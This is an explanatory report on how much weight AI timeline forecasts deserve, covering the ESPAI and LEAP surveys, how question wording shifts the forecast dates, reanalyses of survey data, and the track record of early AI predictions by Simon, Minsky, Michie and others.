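# How much weight expert and futurist forecasts of AI timelines deserve, and how they are received outside futurist circles

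## Who forecasts AI timelines, and what would it mean to give their forecasts weight?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on society. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of intellectual work. AI researchers, skilled general forecasters, the heads of AI companies and a few small research groups publish timelines for AGI or something close to it. Some think it already exists, while others give dates past 2100.

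Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had also shifted over five years from around mid-century toward the near term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the American policy institute RAND, reports that surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power all shifted in the same direction, but that all of these methods have significant limitations.

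### Who makes the forecasts

The oldest regular source of forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Since 2016 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has used it to ask people who publish at top AI conferences when machines will overtake human workers. It drew 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, and Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues later published the peer-reviewed version under the same title.

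AI Impacts collected a fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 answers, and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences used to build the mailing list.

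The case for asking AI researchers is that they know the technology. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and that the answers are one part of the evidence.

Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that also includes members of the public and experts. LEAP draws its experts from a broader group than ESPAI does, with industry leaders, economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026.

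Forecasts also come from open platforms, where anyone can register and answer questions. Metaculus, the best known, combines its users' answers. Each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding later whether the event has happened.

The last group is the most mixed. It includes futurist circles, whose members forecast the long-run course of AI as a main pursuit. One example is the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The group also includes people inside the AI laboratories. Sarma and colleagues report that some credible forecasters, including laboratory leaders, expect AGI within one to four years. Staff at one laboratory, Anthropic, lean the same way. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of them expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American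 adults. Over half also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of American workers. Laboratory staff see new systems before outsiders do, which is a reason to listen to them, but their careers, and often their money, depend on how AI develops.

Some forecasts in this group concern a narrower milestone than AGI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations that AI research projects lasting months will be automated in mid-2028. That would fall well short of automating all work, though it might lead to the rest being automated sooner.

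### What they are forecasting

ESPAI uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can outdo people at every task and also cost less. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build a machine for any occupation that would do the whole job better than a person does, and at a lower cost. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Although the two milestones sound nearly identical, respondents put FAOL more than fifty years later than HLMI.

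Even specialists misread these terms. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the survey was worded to rule out.

AGI has no settled definition. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same results instead sets the bar at top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.) Sarma and colleagues set a lower bar, requiring only that systems do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The news site Cybernews, which polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, set a lower one still. As Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare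 risc al AI* (2026), Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

Shared labels can also mislead. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition no longer includes physical work or the condition about cost.

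Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. The term means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. The closest measure in the recent surveys is LEAP's use of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their impact. Electricity is at Level 8 and agriculture at Level 9, while Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. LEAP's experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will be at Level 8 in 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Together, the last two figures give about a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will have had at least as much impact as agriculture.

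### The latest dates

In order of when people answered, the headline forecasts are these.

| Forecast | When people answered | Milestone | Headline date | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 1,714 AI researchers |
| ESPAI 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | 774 AI researchers |
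| ESPAI 2024 (Portfolio) | December 2024 | HLMI and FAOL | 50% by 2042 (HLMI), 50% by 2098 (FAOL) | 1,580 AI researchers in the whole survey |
| Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | 2025 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, under the site's own criteria | About five years from 2025 | Users of the site |
| AI Futures Project survey (AI Futures Project) | 2025 | HLMI: every cognitive task | Median of 2030 | Participants in its forecasting survey |
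| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI: 90th-percentile professional, non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Expert panel |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | As above | Median of 2047, if before 2100 | Superforecaster panel |
| Cybernews poll (Playtech) | October 2026 | AGI: wide range of intellectual tasks, level of a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists, a further 24.3% say within two years | 103 AI researchers |

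The Metaculus row is the least precise, because Sarma and colleagues say only that forecasts on the site's AGI questions fell from 50 years away to five, even under criteria that include robotics. The Cybernews poll is the newest and smallest. Another 19.4% of its respondents expect AGI in three to five years, so about two thirds think it is already here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4% of respondents say that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

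ESPAI's HLMI is, as defined, a harder target than LEAP's AGI. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and can cost five times as much as people. Yet ESPAI's respondents put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050. This may be partly because ESPAI's question is about feasibility, whereas LEAP's requires a product on the market and a majority of its own panel agreeing that AGI exists. The two surveys also asked different people, which may explain some of the gap. The age of the answers doesn't help explain it, because ESPAI's are older (they were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them) and most forecasts have been getting shorter. The eight-year gap is therefore not a measure of how much the two groups disagree about AI.

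### What a single date leaves out

Nearly all these headline dates are single points from probability distributions, which give the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each year. ESPAI 2023 reported a 50% chance by 2047 but also a 10% chance by 2027, and the 10% may matter more to someone deciding whether to take precautions. Two forecasters with the same median of 2047 can also give very different probabilities for the next five years.

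How ESPAI arrives at its curve matters for reading it. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance the years by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the three points, a lopsided curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail into the future. Then they average the curves of all *n* respondents, year by year:

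F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival by year *t*, and the headline date is the year when the average, F(t), reaches 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

Averaging also mixes disagreement between researchers with each researcher's own uncertainty. If one researcher is almost certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is almost certain that it will arrive in 2090, their average forecast jumps to about 50% in 2030 and stays there for sixty years. That looks like deep uncertainty, even though each researcher is almost certain. So "50% by 2047" does not mean that a typical researcher expects HLMI in 2047.

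People who repeat forecasts also leave out their conditions. ESPAI respondents forecast HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. LEAP's 2050 date depends on a stronger condition. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and *if that happens*, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the curve is roughly straight between those dates, the probability reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058. This calculation is crude because it treats medians taken across many panelists as one person's beliefs. Even so, a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven or eight years too early by the panel's own numbers.

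LEAP's experts give about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039, and about a one in three chance that AI will have an impact as large as agriculture's by 2040. Taken at face value, these forecasts mean the experts think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's strict test for AGI.

### Three senses of "weight"

People who argue about whether to take timelines seriously are often arguing about different things.

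One can treat a forecast as evidence. In that case the reader has an estimate already and asks how much the forecast should move it, which depends on how much likelier this forecast would be if AGI were near than if it were far off. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × P(forecast, if AGI is near) / P(forecast, if AGI is far)

Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, which is odds of 1 to 3. A forecaster then publishes a short timeline, and the reader thinks this forecaster is twice as likely to do so when a short timeline is correct as when it is wrong. The reader should raise the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. If a company head would announce a short timeline whether or not it was correct, his announcement shouldn't change the reader's odds, however much he knows.

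To defer is to go further and adopt someone's estimate because of who holds it, without having judged the reasons. Most people rightly treat weather forecasts this way, since those forecasts are tested every day. Deferring on AI timelines raises two difficulties. People have to choose whom to defer to, and even a single source can give two answers. Someone who defers to the researchers in ESPAI 2024, for example, has to choose between 2042 and 2098 for nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues warn that no one should take their own survey as a reliable guide to objective truth.

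Preparing for AGI does not require belief in any particular date. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts with the scenarios that defence planners use. Planners may never agree on how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they draw up responses anyway because the event is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Whether to prepare depends on stakes, costs and options as well as probabilities, so two people can accept the same forecast and act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the gains from innovation differently.

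A person could therefore think that ESPAI is weak evidence, decline to defer to anyone, and still want a plan for 2030.

### How outsiders can respond

People outside forecasting can ignore a timeline, dispute its date, reject its method, or act on it.

People often ignore forecasts, though not necessarily out of contempt. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, in part because an official can't tell from a forecast of a 20% chance whether any available decision would change that chance.

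Forecasters dispute each other's dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median forecast for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree widely, but both are estimating the same kind of thing, and each could in principle persuade the other.

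A deeper objection is to the method itself. When newspapers reported in January 2024 that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, Scientific American ran *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argued that the survey, ESPAI 2023, may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective. The complaint was about the extinction figure, but if the bias came from who chose to answer, it could also affect the survey's timeline forecasts.

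Acting on a forecast can mean simply writing a short timeline into a contingency plan, or agreeing in advance which developments would require a rethink. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest a rethink if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

Of these responses, only ignoring a forecast and rejecting its method are dismissals, because only they give the forecast no weight. Erdil is not dismissing a forecast of "2031" when he answers "decades". Dismissal is sometimes right, since a number from a worthless method deserves no weight. Unlike someone who ignores a forecast, someone who rejects its method gives a reason that others can check.

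Critics can also object to a method without rejecting it. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report presented this as the probability of the scenario. Critics objected, including a blogger who writes as titotal. The Institute then restored the original wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The report kept the 23% but now presented it as a guess about what other panelists would say.

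## How much do survey answers depend on how the question is asked?

The argument over LEAP's 23% was about the wording of one question. Wording matters even more in ESPAI, and its effect is easier to measure there because AI Impacts gives different researchers different versions of the same question. In the 2023 survey, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at everything ranged from 2040 to 2116, depending on the version.

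### How ESPAI works

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They reached 18,459 by email and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague about the subject to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views, and offered $50 because payment had increased replies in a pilot. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the rounds comparable.

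Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions and is randomly assigned one of two formats, which stays the same throughout. Half receive a set of probabilities and supply the years ("fixed probabilities"), while the other half receive a set of years and supply the probabilities ("fixed years"). Because the groups are assigned at random, as in a drug trial, they should hold much the same views on average. If their answers differ greatly, the difference must come from the questions.

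To turn a respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability into a curve, the team chooses the gamma distribution that makes this sum as small as possible:

(p₁ − G(t₁))² + (p₂ − G(t₂))² + (p₃ − G(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the first probability in the respondent's answer, t₁ is the corresponding year, and G(t₁) is the gamma curve's probability for that year. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass through two of a respondent's three points but not all three. Adamczewski found that the worst fits match two points and miss the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. These errors mostly cancel out when the team averages everyone's curves.

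The team also had to clean up the answers. Some people typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the team subtracted 2023. It recorded "never" as 100 million years. Another 196 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, and the team discarded those answers because the chance that something will have happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. Some respondents were evidently in a hurry or found the format confusing.

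### A year or a probability

A fixed-probabilities question asks, for example, in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 50%. A fixed-years question asks how likely HLMI is within a given period, such as the next 20 years. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both.

They don't. These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, as Adamczewski tabulates them.

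| Milestone | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The median researcher in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median researcher in the second group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After fitting and averaging the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. The widely cited 2047 estimate comes from combining the two groups with equal weight.

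The effect also appears for individual jobs. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of respondents thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in forecasts that 296 researchers had given, mostly in late 2019. Its milestone was easier than HLMI, since machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format gave timelines that were 57% shorter, which would turn 40 years into 17. When respondents' backgrounds and the survey's features were tested together, only the format significantly predicted the length of a person's timeline. The effect was about the same size in ESPAI's 2023 survey,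 where the fixed-probabilities format gave timelines for HLMI that were 50% shorter.

It is unclear which format is more accurate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) knew of research documenting the effect when they reported the first ESPAI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They found no clear guidance on which format to trust, so they averaged the two, and AI Impacts has kept doing so. Averaging is reasonable given this uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the error. If one of the formats is accurate, the 2047 estimate is off by seven to ten years in an unknown direction.

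One possible cause is that a fixed-probabilities question presupposes that there is a year by which HLMI is 90% likely. A person who doubts this has to type "never" or an enormous number, but in the fixed-years format they can simply answer 5%. The fixed-years format may also influence answers, because its horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that these are the sensible years to think about. The surveys can't separate these possibilities.

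### Every task or every job

Whether a question asks for a year or a probability changes the timeline for high-level machine intelligence by roughly a factor of two. Asking about jobs instead of tasks has a larger effect. Grace and colleagues give the following dates for a 50% chance in the first three survey rounds.

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every job) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
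| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In their original paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away. That FAOL date is two years later than the one they now give. In the 2024 round, the gap between HLMI and FAOL was 56 years.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come only slightly later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), at most. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every task in any job. They could still lack only the ability to put the tasks together, which could fairly be called a task too. HLMI arguably also covers tasks that nobody does for a living, in which case FAOL should come first. Yet in 2023 the respondents gave HLMI a better than even chance by 2051, and when Adamczewski reran the original method for FAOL, he found only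 a 20% chance by the same year.

Different people answered the two questions, so few if any contradicted themselves. But the groups were random samples from the same pool of researchers, and chance doesn't produce a 69-year gap between the answers of groups of many hundreds of people.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting doesn't explain it either. The median respondent gave a 50% date 20 years away for every task and 70 years away for every job. Curve-fitting does make the 2116 date less certain, because the fixed-years group gave no answers about dates more than 50 years away, and their forecasts beyond that point are extrapolated from the gamma curve.

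Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several.

The first explanation is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have been allowing for wars and collapses. The raw answers allow a rough test. The average respondent gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12% chance. If the two milestones are the same event and disruption alone explains the difference, researchers must see about a 65% chance of a disruption large enough to stop AI progress within 20 years. It's hard to imagine that most of them believe this.

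Respondents may also have thought of jobs as including physical work and of tasks as mainly mental. That would make FAOL harder, since it would require good robots. However, before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and they most often named computer and mathematical work (91 mentions), followed by science (77). If they had placed FAOL later because it requires robots, they would probably have named more physical jobs, such as plumbing.

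A third suggestion is that respondents, like Sarma and colleagues, took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced the workers. This misreading could explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if they expected employers to wait seven decades before switching to machines that are both better and cheaper.

The order of the questions may matter as well. Before they reach FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that will be automated last. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than reading the words "every task" does. The 2016 data offer some support for this. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in North America put HLMI 74 years away, but the automation of AI research 124 years away. For respondents from Asia,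 the figures were 30 and 109 years. So asking about a single concrete job, even one with hardly any physical work, produced later dates than asking about "every task". The groups behind these figures can't have been large, as only 352 people took the whole survey.

Of the four suggestions, the last fits the evidence best, though nobody has tested it by changing the order of the questions. It doesn't show which date is better. Thinking about real jobs might make people more careful, in which case the HLMI dates are too early. It might also make them focus on the hardest job they can imagine and give all the others the same late date.

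AI Impacts has a third way of asking, which uses neither milestone. Researchers estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they entered it. If a researcher has spent five years in a field and thinks it has covered 20% of the distance, the remaining 80% will take 20 years at the same speed. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, according to Grace and colleagues, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This only modestly supports the HLMI date, because each researcher judged one area of AI, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the median one.

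### Merging the two questions

Adamczewski concludes that if HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question, analysts should pool the answers, as AI Impacts already does with answers to its fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. His reanalysis of the 2023 data gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or jobs by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
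|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method (Adamczewski's rerun) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He made four changes, and they matter to very different degrees.

He replaced the gamma distribution with curves he designed to pass through all three of each respondent's points. Of his changes, he is most confident that this one improves the numbers, but it barely affects them.

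Pooling the questions matters much more, and is the main reason the 50% date moves from 2047 into the 2070s. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers until the two counted equally. He is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. That seems right, because a date in the 2070s lies between two groups of answers and represents neither especially well, and the equal weighting is a choice. He concedes that a purist could call expert opinion on the question undefined, but replies that the purist would then have to split up the 2047 figure too, since it already mixes two formats whose answers differ by a factor of two.

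The third change was to use the median respondent's probability for each year, where the original team used the average. A few people with extreme views can pull an average a long way. The median probability of FAOL within 20 years was 2%, but the average was 12%. Using the median lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones, so the whole forecast becomes more confident. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question did under the original method (2110 and 2843). The median must be responsible, because pooling averages would give a date between those two. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and his 2103 date depends on that choice.

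Zhang and colleagues found something similar with another method, which takes the median of each of the gamma curves' two parameters. Their 50% date hardly changed, but the curve around it became steeper, which suggests that the aggregation method mostly affects how sure the experts appear to be.

Adamczewski shows how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. The graphs in earlier reports had a narrow band around the average curve, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of opinion. The band was a confidence interval, which measures how precisely the survey estimated the average, and with a large sample it will be narrow even if respondents disagree widely.

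He also checked which results other writers repeat. Of the first 20 papers he found citing the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither. The sample is tiny, but if it is typical, research papers that give a date mostly report the earlier one and leave out the later one, which would make readers doubt the earlier date.

### LEAP's three scenarios

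AI Impacts can detect wording effects in ESPAI because it randomises the wording. Most forecasting questions have only one version, so people have to guess how another would have changed the answers. This was the case in the late 2025 dispute over LEAP's scenario question.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours and resolve most customer service complaints, and some homes have robots that unload the dishwasher with occasional help. There was no option for less progress. A critic argued that calling this "slow" makes larger advances seem normal and pushes the answers upward. One of the report's co-authors replied that the question asked only which scenario would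 match *best*, so the slow one also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought it had already come true. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the labels had no effect. To test that, the institute would have to give some panelists a version with a fourth, lower option.

The other complaint was that the panelists had predicted a share of the panel and not a probability. The two can differ a good deal. If *r* is a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would say "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would say so if it didn't, then the panelist should expect a share of:

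r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance of happening. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to report it even if it doesn't. If asked what share of the panel will report rapid progress, she should answer 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 30%, although she gives it a 20% chance. The two figures are sure to match only if the panel never makes a mistake.

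Few people will do this calculation in the middle of a long questionnaire. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as though the question asked for a plain probability. The institute made the same mistake in its report, which it corrected by early December 2025.

The institute asked in this roundabout way because people will disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote of the panel gives a definite result against which to score the forecasts. One of its researchers also replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism had no large effect on the results. Even so, this was the question closest to what most readers wanted to know, and the revision can't correct the answers. Some panelists probably gave a probability and others a share, so the 23% mixes the two in unknown proportions.

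### What survives

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if small changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, even the combined answers to any one version are not an accurate guide. They cite an extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold between two question formats. Wording affects timelines less drastically, but it can still move the date from 2040 to 2116, which makes the date too unreliable to plan around.

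Changes between surveys should be more reliable than the dates themselves. If a wording makes every forecast too long or too short by the same factor in each round, it doesn't affect the proportional change. The 2022 and 2023 surveys support this. The HLMI timeline fell from 37 years to 24, and the FAOL timeline from 142 years to 93. Both fell by about 35%, although the two questions produce dates many decades apart. In the 2024 round they fell again, to about 18 and 74 years. Respondents from the conferences added in 2023 don't explain that year's drop, since those from the two original conferences gave very similar answers.

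Between 2016 and 2022, even the direction of change depended on the question. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. AI Impacts also asked again about 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues report that by 2022 and 2023 the forecasts for 15 of them had moved later. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019, which rules out a change in who was answering. These respondents' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The shift wasn't statistically significant in so small a sample, but it offers no sign that timelines were already getting shorter. In the same years, though, researchers' forecast for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

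There is good evidence that AI researchers' timelines became much shorter after 2022, but little evidence of a steady trend before that. The surveys alone can't show whether the shorter timelines are more accurate. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers may have learned something important from it or overreacted to it.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust and credible the survey is. Grace and colleagues argue that everyone has to rely on educated guesses about AI, and that people who know the technology and have watched it develop are among the best placed to make them. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the individual guesses are poor.

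The first point is reasonable, and nobody has proposed an obviously better group. The argument from averages is weaker, because averaging cancels out errors only when they point in different directions. If a question's wording pushes most respondents the same way, adding more respondents won't remove the error. AI Impacts' best protection against this is that it asks in several ways and publishes the results of each.

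That also makes it possible to look for conclusions that hold under every wording. One is that respondents, on average, see some chance of HLMI or FAOL by 2033. The average respondent in the fixed-years group gave HLMI an 18% chance by then. The average for FAOL, the version that yields the latest dates, was still 6%, though this came from a minority of respondents and the median answer was zero.

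## How have older predictions by AI experts and futurists turned out?

People who distrust AI timelines often point out that several of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s and 1960s wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying AI timelines for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources of the best-known forecasts. He found that the record was poor, but less absurd than people usually claim.

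### What the pioneers predicted

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | In twenty years machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines design better machines and science explodes: "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 |
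| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About the 1990s |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky, according to *Life* magazine | "In from three to eight years", a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–1978 |

None of these events happened by the predicted date. The easiest of them, a computer beating the world chess champion, happened in 1997, thirty years late.

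Simon's often-quoted 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" by 1980 comes from a passage about economics. He expected people in 1980 to keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. He therefore may not have meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. He was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do all the work a person could, at any price.

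The 1970 Minsky quotation may not be genuine. Brad Darrach, the journalist who reported it, misspelled the name of the robot his article was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. He recalled having agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine would take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier view as more cautious than it was. The 1967 forecast, however, is in Minsky's own writing.

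Some people were skeptical at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser, who read the report half a century later, judged Dreyfus largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, though he concedes that he can't know how it would have struck him without hindsight. AI researchers barely responded to Dreyfus. A reader in 1965 would have done better to weigh his arguments than to compare his credentials with Simon's.

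Most early AI papers made no dated predictions. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving quotations come disproportionately from optimists.

### Michie's poll

The earliest known survey supports this. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

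Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, reads the middle group differently. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so she takes the 32% to have chosen "fifty years". On her reading, the median answer was 50 years, and almost three quarters of respondents chose 50 or more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) also reports that most expected a wait of 50 years or more. But someone who expected 35 years would have had to round to 20 or 50, so the true median could be a good deal shorter. On either reading, nearly three quarters of these scientists thought the wait would be longer than 20 years, when Simon's deadline was only eight years away.

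The poll has other weaknesses. Nobody asked respondents how confident they were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish how respondents were chosen or whether Michie ran the poll himself. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for such predictions and that he could only record samples of opinion.

The median respondent in the 1972 poll expected human-level AI in about fifty years, or around 2022. How wrong that was depends on when it actually arrives. If it arrives in the early 2030s, the forecast will have been off by about ten years over a sixty-year wait, which would be impressive. If it takes until 2100, the forecast will look about as wrong as Simon's. Some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would say that the forecast has already come true.

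### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A handful of quotations and one poll can't settle whether experts have any skill. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled from literature published since 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI of roughly human ability.

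Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he took that year. For a survey he took the median expert's answer, so Michie's survey of 67 scientists counts as one prediction, the same as a single remark by Good. When someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

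The predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common even among experts. Many predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, including 21 of the 62 labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did not visibly improve on amateurs' guesses and might be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

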